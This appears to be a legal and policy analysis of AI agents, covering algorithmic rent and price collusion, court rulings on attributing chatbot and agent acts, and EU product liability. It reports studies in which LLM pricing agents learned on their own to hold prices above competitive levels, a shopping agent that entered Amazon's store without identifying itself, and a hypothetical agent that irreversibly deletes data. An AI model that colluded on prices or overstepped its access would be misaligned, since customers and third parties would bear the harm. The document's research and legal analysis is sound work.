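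The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. It alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed, through RealPage, to share confidential data and align their prices, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-pricing software. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure does not show how much rents would have risen without the software. RealPage denies wrongdoing and says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

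### The settlements

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting fault. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

| What the Justice Department alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| The software used competitors' confidential data to price a building | RealPage may not use such data when it calculates a rent, with two limited exceptions |
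| It trained its models on competitors' confidential data | Confidential training data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease; existing models may distinguish states but not smaller areas |
| It never recommended a rent below a floor, but often went above a ceiling | Limits on rises and falls must be symmetrical, and each landlord sets its own |
| Landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not hold or assist such discussions |

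The settlement also bars RealPage from requiring or rewarding acceptance of its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years but can end after four.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) objects that the settlement's terms restrict data more than they restrict pricing rules. Without confidential data, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, and each could safely raise rents by 10% because it expected the others to do something similar. The institute also worries that landlords can still enter data they have themselves gathered about competitors. The department considered eight public comments and stood by the settlement.

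Renters sued separately. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that in October 2026 a court approved settlements of nearly $360 million with RealPage and landlords. The settlements cover people who paid rent as far back as October 2018, so some have waited eight years.

Other cases continue. The Justice Department filed proposed settlements with the landlords Willow Bridge in July and Pinnacle in September. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whose claims the private deals settled. In the federal government's case, RealPage argues that its deal with the Justice Department leaves the states nothing to pursue. The states dispute this.

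### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

RealPage connected landlords. Separate pricing programs can also keep prices high without a company connecting their users, because each program can make the other's price cut less profitable by cutting its own price in response.

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles that cost them $20 each. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 80 − 2*p* + *r* kettles a week. The competitive price is $40, because when both shops charge that, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge $50. The table gives one shop's weekly profit if these are the only two prices available.

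| | Rival charges $50 | Rival charges $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $50 | $900 | $600 |
| Shop charges $40 | $1,000 | $800 |

In a single week, each shop does better by charging $40, whatever its rival does. Over many weeks, a shop may do better by staying at $50. If both start at $50 and one cuts its price to $40, it earns an extra $100 in the first week. If the rival then charges $40 for good, the shop that cut first earns $800 a week instead of $900. That loss cancels the gain by the end of the second week, and the shop is worse off from then on.

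How much the later losses matter depends on how patient the shop is. If it values a dollar next week at δ dollars today, those losses are worth 100 × δ / (1 − δ) dollars today. The threat works if this is at least the $100 gain, which is true when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.95, the shop would give up later profit worth $1,900 today to gain $100.

The threat is weaker if the rival notices the cut late. With a four-week delay, the shop collects the extra $100 four times before the punishment begins, and δ must be at least 0.84 for the threat to deter the cut. Limits on data about competitors can therefore help customers, although many shops and landlords advertise their prices publicly.

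When both shops charge $50 for a kettle, 60 customers a week pay $10 too much and another 20 sales are lost. The shops have not communicated, and an inspector who examined either one alone would find its price plausible.

### Experiments with pricing agents

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to respond to a price cut by lowering prices for several periods. Critics doubted that companies would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them.

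Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two firms that each used a separate GPT-4 agent to set prices. In every period, each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents were not given the demand formula or told that their competitor was a computer. Under that formula, with a unit cost of $1, competing firms would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.92.

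The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In one they added that it should avoid "actions which undermine profitability", and in the other that a lower price usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the prompt about undermining profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A compliance officer would have had little reason to object to that prompt.

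Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause. The agents' notes contained 239 sentences mentioning price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that this concern affected its behaviour. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

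*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) replicated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again produced higher prices and profits than the second, although the results were less monopolistic than with GPT-4.

### Whether the effect survives in real markets

Cooperation is easy for two identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests sellers that differ. Some agents had instructions to value future profits and others to value only immediate ones, and some had less information about their competitor's past prices. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

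| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One with less price data | +7% | +42% |
| Three patient agents | +36% | – |
| Four patient agents | +11% | – |
| Five patient agents | +3% | – |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. The DeepSeek results support this better than the GPT-5-mini results do. Agents that differed from each other but ran on GPT-5-mini still charged 36% to 42% above the competitive price, more than the matched pair running on DeepSeek. There were only five GPT-5-mini runs per condition. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one also left prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. A regulator should therefore not assume that differences between sellers will prevent collusion.

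With three sellers, the agents reached higher prices than with two, but with five they never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 periods. An online marketplace with many sellers may therefore be safer than a town with two petrol stations.

How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), identical agents in one set-up moved towards the competitive price, while those in another could coordinate on higher ones. The evidence on telling agents not to collude is mixed. Such an instruction pushed GPT-5-mini's prices below the competitive level, but a warning in Garra's experiment only reduced the amount by which prices exceeded it. A firm also has little reason to give an instruction that lowers its profits, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had.

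There is less evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This fits the theory, but those algorithms were not language-model agents, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms have adopted such agents too recently for large-scale public data to exist. The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without being told to. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in real markets or how much it costs customers.

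### Why cartel law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two companies that secretly agree to charge $50 break this law, but they generally do not if each independently chooses that price after watching the other's prices, even though customers pay the same.

Courts treat matching a rival's price differently from agreeing on prices because a shop that matches may be competing, and a judge could hardly order it to ignore a price displayed across the street. But this rule is based on the assumption that keeping prices high without an agreement is difficult. If agents can do it quickly and easily, more of the harm will fall outside the law.

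RealPage was a comparatively easy target because it had contracts with the landlords and pooled their data. In the Pinnacle case, the Justice Department argues that landlords who adopted RealPage's software, understanding its likely effect, agreed with RealPage to align their pricing. Because of the settlements, that theory did not go to trial. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because the licences did not themselves restrain competition between the hotels. The guests who sued did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

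Two kettle shops with separate agents have no such contract. The Sherman Act's rules on monopoly do not cover them either, since neither shop dominates the market. *Operational Agency* proposes using a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent. This could help show what one firm built its software to do, but it would not be enough to prove an agreement, because two firms can intend the same thing without agreeing on it.

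### What California and New York changed

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, restricts "common pricing algorithms", meaning any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends.

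The state also made it easier to bring a case. A plaintiff must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer needs to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. More cases should therefore reach discovery, where the plaintiff can demand prompts and action logs. The plaintiff must still prove an agreement or coercion. If two shops each ask an agent to maximise profit and nobody pressures them, AB 325 probably does not apply, even if both agents run on the same model.

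New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from several landlords, analyses it and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations can break the law without any separate agreement with other landlords. This answers much of the American Antitrust Institute's concern about shared pricing rules. A landlord's own AI agent that reads competitors' advertisements might also be covered, although the legislature was mainly concerned with shared services like RealPage's.

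### Checking a whole market

Every kettle shop could pass an audit while its customers overpaid, so someone has to examine several firms together. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools have a similar weakness, since each covers the tool one employer uses. Limits like those on trading software would not help either, because a $50 price might not breach any of them. An impact assessment would probably describe the agent as a way to set prices efficiently, and the shop could not say how its agent would interact with a competitor's agent that the shop had never seen.

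| Approach | What it could detect or prevent | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator access to firms' prices, costs and logs | High prices in real markets, even without an agreement | Confidential data and skilled staff; slow results |
| Simulated markets with the firms' own agents | Agents likely to sustain high prices, before release | Results depend on the number and type of sellers |
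| Ban on sharing confidential data | Quick detection of a competitor's price cut | Agents can still watch public prices |
| Ban on shared pricing software | Common rules that move prices together | Small firms lose a useful tool; separate agents remain |

#### Data from several firms

A regulator with data from several firms could compare cities where most landlords use pricing agents with similar cities where few do, before and after adoption. It would need data on costs and vacancies as well as rents, since rents also rise when a city attracts more people. Even then, it might need a year or more of data to separate the software's effect from other causes. If the data leaked, it would help competitors punish price cuts.

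Regulators cannot detect every form of collusion from prices alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models divided products between them. Each firm might then charge a normal-looking price to customers who no longer had an alternative, so regulators should also check which firms sell which products, and where.

#### Tests before release

A faster option is simulation, in which an auditor could run the agents of all the main sellers together and compare their prices with the competitive level. The auditor could also use Fish and colleagues' method to reset a run, make one seller cut its price and record how the others respond. Matching the cut is normal competition, but if the others keep their prices low after the first seller has raised its price again, and then all return to the old level together, their response looks more like punishment.

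The test would need the same number of sellers as the real market, since prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment ranged from 3% to 36% above the competitive level depending on how many sellers there were. Firms would also have to give the auditor their prompts and models, but a firm could rewrite its prompt the day after the test. This approach suits markets with a few large sellers better than those with thousands of small ones.

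#### Bans and penalties

A ban on sharing confidential data is easier to enforce because an inspector can check what enters the software, and the RealPage settlement provides a working model. A complete ban would hurt new landlords, who have little data of their own. The settlement therefore lets RealPage use records from another metropolitan area when a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable data.

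Banning shared software would address the problem of firms sharing pricing rules, but a small landlord cannot easily build a replacement. Extending the ban to the underlying language models would be impractical because many firms depend on a few developers.

As a stronger incentive, Garra deducted expected damages from the simulated agents' profits, and prices fell close to the competitive level. Adding a new seller that set prices at random lowered them further. To copy the damages measure, a legislature would have to make firms liable for high prices even when they had no agreement to fix them. Courts would need to estimate the competitive price in each case, and a firm that charged more because its product was unusually good might have to pay damages. Helping new sellers enter a market carries less of this risk, but it is hard to do quickly in housing.

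#### A place to start

The cheapest first step would be to require suppliers of pricing software to report what share of each local market uses their product to set prices. A landlord filling in an impact assessment usually does not know how many competitors use the same product, but the supplier does. The regulator could reserve data collection and simulation for markets where that share is high or where there are few sellers. These reports would not identify pricing agents that sellers run independently, so the regulator would have to find those in other ways, for example by asking large sellers whether software sets their prices.

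The RealPage settlement gives the Justice Department a chance to try market-level monitoring. The department can seek further remedies within five years if the settlement fails to fully redress the alleged violations, and the American Antitrust Institute wants it to track rents in the affected cities during that time. If rents there stay high compared with similar cities, the department would have evidence that restricting data was not enough.

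## Court rulings and statutes on whose act an automated act is

In law, attribution means assigning an act to a particular person or company. When software gives wrong advice, turns down a job applicant or shops on another company's website, the company behind it may argue that the act was someone else's. A landlord that uses pricing software, by contrast, can hardly deny that it charged the rent. Recent court cases on attribution concern chatbots, hiring software, search summaries and a shopping agent. Only the shopping agent is an AI agent, so the other rulings are evidence about agents only by analogy.

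### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that said customers could not claim after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

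Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

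The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts, neither side had a lawyer, and Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The comparison of the chatbot with a static web page also suits software that only provides information. If an AI agent cancelled a passenger's ticket by mistake, a court would need a different comparison, because a static page cannot cancel a ticket.

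### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. He alleges that its recommendation system has a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning it disadvantages some groups whether or not anyone intended it. US discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer.

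In July 2024 a federal court in California let discrimination claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes that an employer's agent counts as an "employer" under the federal discrimination laws, so Workday itself could be liable. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning here, a person or company that acts for another, and therefore refers to Workday, not its software.

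The court rejected a second theory, that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. An AI agent that searches a résumé database and writes to promising people does recruit candidates, so its supplier would be more likely than Workday to be held liable under this theory. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court thought the supplier or the employer was doing the recruiting.

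Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court conditionally certified the age claims in May 2025, for a group that may include millions of applicants. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. In June 2026 the trial court granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to the headline of Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). This was not a final ruling on the merits, so the applicants still have to prove that the software discriminated.

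### The German rulings on search summaries and chatbots

Google's AI Overviews answer a search query in a short text above the usual links. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

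The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search eight days later produced much the same text. They sued, and on 28 May the Munich regional court (LG München I (2026)) prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

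German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an interference with another's rights and someone who only contributes to it. A search engine that lists links normally only contributes, so it has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that its AI overviews deserved the same treatment, since they summarised other people's websites and users could check the links. The court disagreed because the overviews had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

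The court also worried that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false statements, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, there might be no remedy for less obvious ones. An AI agent that combines several sources and acts on a false conclusion would create the same gap in liability.

A Munich court treated a statement in Google's AI Overviews as Google's own for the purpose of liability, but gave it less free-speech protection than a human author's opinion would have received. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* attributes the weaker protection to the court's view that an algorithm had produced the overview's opinions and they expressed nobody's conviction.

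In granting the injunction, the Munich court stated that a person who causes this kind of interference must stop it regardless of fault. To claim damages for lost sales under the German Civil Code's general rule, the publisher would also have had to prove intent or negligence.

Two weeks earlier, the appeal court in Hamm had ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot gave false answers about whether its doctors were specialists. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct under unfair-competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with the Canadian one, because the Hamm court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

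On 1 June a Berlin court considered AI Overviews that named branded perfumes and linked to cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks for its own advertising, according to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026). Every statement had a matching search result, and Google does not sell perfume. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the German courts converging and concludes, too broadly given this ruling, that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output.

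The case law is also unsettled. Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026), and the clinic may take its case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not access its store. A signal from Comet that an AI agent was in use would have let Amazon block the agent, but Perplexity chose not to have Comet send one.

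Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. In March 2026 the trial court ordered Perplexity to stop. It found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

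The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough, because it found that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari does not choose its own steps, whereas Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy.

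The court read "access" to mean entering a computer system, and the Act punishes "whoever" does so, which it read to mean a person. It also reasoned that the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, but Perplexity's servers never did so directly. Because the Act is mainly a criminal law, the court had to resolve any real ambiguity against liability. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity.

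An older case suggested the opposite. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. The judges in the Amazon case said the court had assumed in the earlier case, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook.

The ruling may give developers a reason to run their agents on the customer's computer. If an agent ran its browser on the developer's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly and the main factual basis for the decision would no longer apply, though the customer might notice no difference. The court expressly left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry.

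The Ninth Circuit's ruling is in some tension with the Munich ruling, which attributed the overviews to Google partly because only Google could influence the algorithms. Perplexity guided the Assistant's steps, yet the Ninth Circuit attributed the entry to the customer. A court has good reason to interpret a criminal statute more narrowly than a law that protects reputations. Still, a company could be responsible for what its agent writes about a shop but not for the agent's entry into that shop's website.

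Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's objection that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents enter their systems. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service, but those terms bind its customers, so to enforce the ban it would have to act against the people it wants to sell to. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

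### Contracts that software makes

In contract law, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this broad enough to include modern AI agents. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act therefore prevents a company from arguing that software cannot make a contract, but leaves the court to decide whom the software's action binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, goes a little further by allowing two electronic agents to make a contract with each other even if no person saw the terms.

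The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own law. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the Model Law attributes an automated action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this. However, the other party may not rely on the action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

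Suppose a hotel's booking agent sells a $300 suite for $3. If nothing like this has happened before, the hotel could not reasonably have expected it, and any customer should realise it is a mistake, so the customer cannot insist on the room. A customer would take a price of $240 for an ordinary discount, so the hotel would be bound by it. If the same fault had occurred a month earlier and the hotel had not fixed it, the hotel could have expected another $3 sale and could not use this rule, though the ordinary law on mistakes might still help it.

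The model law sensibly divides risk between the parties to a contract, but it does not cover harm to third parties. If the booking agent wrongly told guests that the restaurant next door had closed, the restaurant, which has no contract with the hotel, would have to sue in tort.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others).

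Imagine that the same hotel has an AI agent to manage its heating. During a frost, the agent turns off the heating in an empty wing, a pipe bursts and water floods the shop next door. The hotel may not say that the agent made the decision alone. It may still say that:

- the pipe was already leaking before the frost (causation)
- nobody could have expected the agent to turn off the heating in a frost (foreseeability)
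- the agent's supplier had ignored reports of the same fault (comparative fault).

The foreseeability defence lets defendants bring back much of the argument that AB 316 excludes, because "the agent did it by itself" and "we could not have known that the agent would do it" rely on largely the same facts. The outcome may again depend on how broadly the court describes the event. Burst pipes in an unheated building are easy to foresee, but the agent's exact reasoning for saving energy that night is not. Abungu's proposal to define foreseeable harm broadly would therefore make AB 316 more useful to victims.

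AB 316 may not have changed many outcomes. Air Canada lost its case in 2024 without any such law, and courts rarely accept that software is to blame in place of its owner. The statute should save claimants the cost of answering that argument, but it does not create a new right to compensation or determine how the developer and the deployer should split any damages.

### Agency law as a diagnosis

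*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares AI agents with human agents, using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent will have more information than the user about how it is making the money, which is a problem of information. It also has wide discretion, because the instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable or whether it may recruit other agents. There is a problem of loyalty too, since the agent may act in the interests of someone else, such as a company whose products it sells.

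People who employ human agents reduce these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that any of the three will work well on AI agents, partly because their decisions are hard to interpret. A bonus or the threat of dismissal can motivate a salesperson, but not software. Developers can reward behaviour during training, but the user who instructs the agent has no part in that. The threat of damages still works on the companies that build and use the agent, so Kolt's argument supports holding them liable.

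Agency law does not literally fit AI agents. The leading US definition of agency, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and software cannot consent. The rules on authority are easier to apply. A company gives an agent apparent authority if the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. This test does not depend on the agent's mental state, so a court can apply it to software by looking at the permissions the company granted and how it presented the agent to customers.

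### Judging software that has no intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a defendant intended or knew. During the Amazon hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If the answer is no, a company might avoid those rules by giving the work to software.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and propose judging them by objective standards of conduct. A court could ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or presume that the actor intended the foreseeable consequences. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the software would have to meet those standards, since the software cannot pay damages or be punished.

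This works well for ordinary accidents, because negligence law already uses an objective standard. It is riskier in criminal law, where a presumption of intent could make a user guilty of hacking because an agent acted in a way the user never imagined. The Ninth Circuit refused to expose users to criminal liability for ordinary shopping. The standard could reasonably be stricter for companies than for individual users, and stricter in civil claims than in prosecutions.

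### The employee analogy

A victim can hold an employer vicariously liable without proving that the employer was careless, but only if the employee committed a legal wrong. An AI agent cannot commit one because it has no legal status and so owes nobody a duty.

The gap can leave victims worse off when a company replaces staff with software. Suppose an insurance broker renews 10,000 policies a year. Its staff carelessly let 20 of them lapse, costing each customer $2,000, and the broker pays the full $40,000. It then switches to an AI agent that lets only five lapse. Those five customers lose $10,000 in total, but to recover it in negligence they must show that the broker chose, tested or supervised the agent badly. If the broker did all three well, it may owe them nothing.

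A legislature could close the gap by making a company liable whenever its agent does something that would be a wrong if an employee did it. Britain's "traffic infractions" for self-driving vehicles rely on a similar comparison with a human driver. Under such a law, the broker would owe at most $10,000, so it would still save at least $30,000 by switching to the safer system.

Comparing an agent with a human would be a poor way to judge rapid, repeated errors, as it is in automated trading. An agent may also make a mistake that no person would make but that its makers could not have prevented at reasonable cost. The company would still have to pay, as it does when a well-trained employee is careless. This is defensible because the company gets the savings from automation, but it is a form of strict liability, and legislators should adopt it openly.

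Employers are also not liable for everything an employee does, so a company could claim that its agent acted outside its job. The agent's permissions offer a practical test of that claim. If the company gave the booking agent access to the hotel's customer list, it should not be able to say that emailing those customers was outside the agent's job.

### Attribution does not prove fault

Deciding whose act it was rarely decides the whole case. The table shows what else mattered in each dispute.

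| Case | Whose act | What else the claimant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline's | Lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Plausibly Workday's, as the employers' agent | That the software disadvantaged a protected group |
| Munich ruling | Google's | That the statements unlawfully damaged the publisher; no fault needed for an injunction |
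| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Probably the customer's | Lack of authorisation and a loss, which the court did not reach |

*Moffatt* is the clearest example, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with attribution and care separately. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so after deciding that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's, the tribunal still had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It found that the airline had not, mainly because Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. The airline also offered no evidence that it had tested the chatbot.

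If Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot with 5,000 fare questions every week, corrected each error it found, and had never seen this one, Moffatt might have lost, even though the statement would still have been the airline's. AB 316 would not have blocked this defence, because the airline would be relying on its own care and not on the chatbot's autonomy. The defence could succeed more often with AI agents, since even a careful company cannot test every sequence of steps an agent might choose.

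The company almost always holds the evidence about testing. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline knew what the bereavement fare would have been but provided no evidence of it, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure when it calculated damages. Courts could similarly infer that a company was careless if it cannot produce test results and an action log for an agent that caused harm. A company that had tested its agent properly could still defend itself, and the victim would not have to prove what happened inside a system they had never seen.

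## The EU Product Liability Directive and behaviour learned after sale

From 9 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage that defective products cause to people. It replaces a directive from 1985, counts software as a product, and covers behaviour that a product learns after sale. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that it tested its AI agent carefully, as it might in a negligence claim. But the victim must still show that the product was defective, and the directive compensates only a few types of loss.

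### Which countries are ready

A directive binds governments, so a victim generally can't rely on it against a company until national law contains it. The law firm Reed Smith's client alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws by late summer 2026, twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Nicolas confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that Germany passed its law in October.

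Other member states will transpose the directive late. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a notice from its parliament, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) found no government bill in Austria's parliament five days before the deadline.

The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The text as first published gave the date as 9 December, and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, repeats that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, the preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change came from an AI system's continuous learning. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules once it has been substantially modified.

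### The same deletion in a family and a company

Suppose that in January 2027 a software company starts selling customers in Germany an agent that tidies cloud storage. In March it mistakes two folders for duplicates and permanently deletes them with their backups. One held a family's 20,000 photographs and the other a furniture company's customer records. The family pays a specialist €1,500, who recovers 15,000 of the photographs. The furniture company spends €9,000 rebuilding its records and loses €25,000 in sales.

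| Loss | Recoverable under the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The family's €1,500 bill | Yes, if the agent was defective | The Directive covers destroyed private data, including the cost of restoring it |
| The family's distress over the other 5,000 photographs | Depends on the country | National law decides whether to compensate non-material loss |
| The company's €9,000 bill | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the data were for professional use |
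| The company's €25,000 in lost sales | No | The loss follows from damage that the Directive excludes |

If the family could have downloaded the photographs again for free, it would have had no material loss to claim for. A claim can be small, however. Januschewsky notes that people bore the first €500 of property damage themselves under the old rules, but that the new Directive has no threshold. Covington (2025) likewise describes property damage "of any amount" as recoverable.

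The Directive's exclusion for professional use is broader for data than for objects. If the agent deletes a collection of family pictures and client work, all of which a freelance photographer uses professionally, the Directive does not cover the loss. If the agent destroyed a laptop that the photographer used for both private and professional purposes, the Directive would cover the laptop, because it excludes only property used exclusively for work.

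The furniture company would have to sue under its contract or national law. The supplier's terms might limit its liability to €240, the price of a year's subscription, and a business customer may be bound by that limit. The same clause would not bind the family, because the Directive bars contracts from limiting the liability it creates. PocketOS, where data was deleted in 2026, is also a company, so it would be in the same position as the furniture company.

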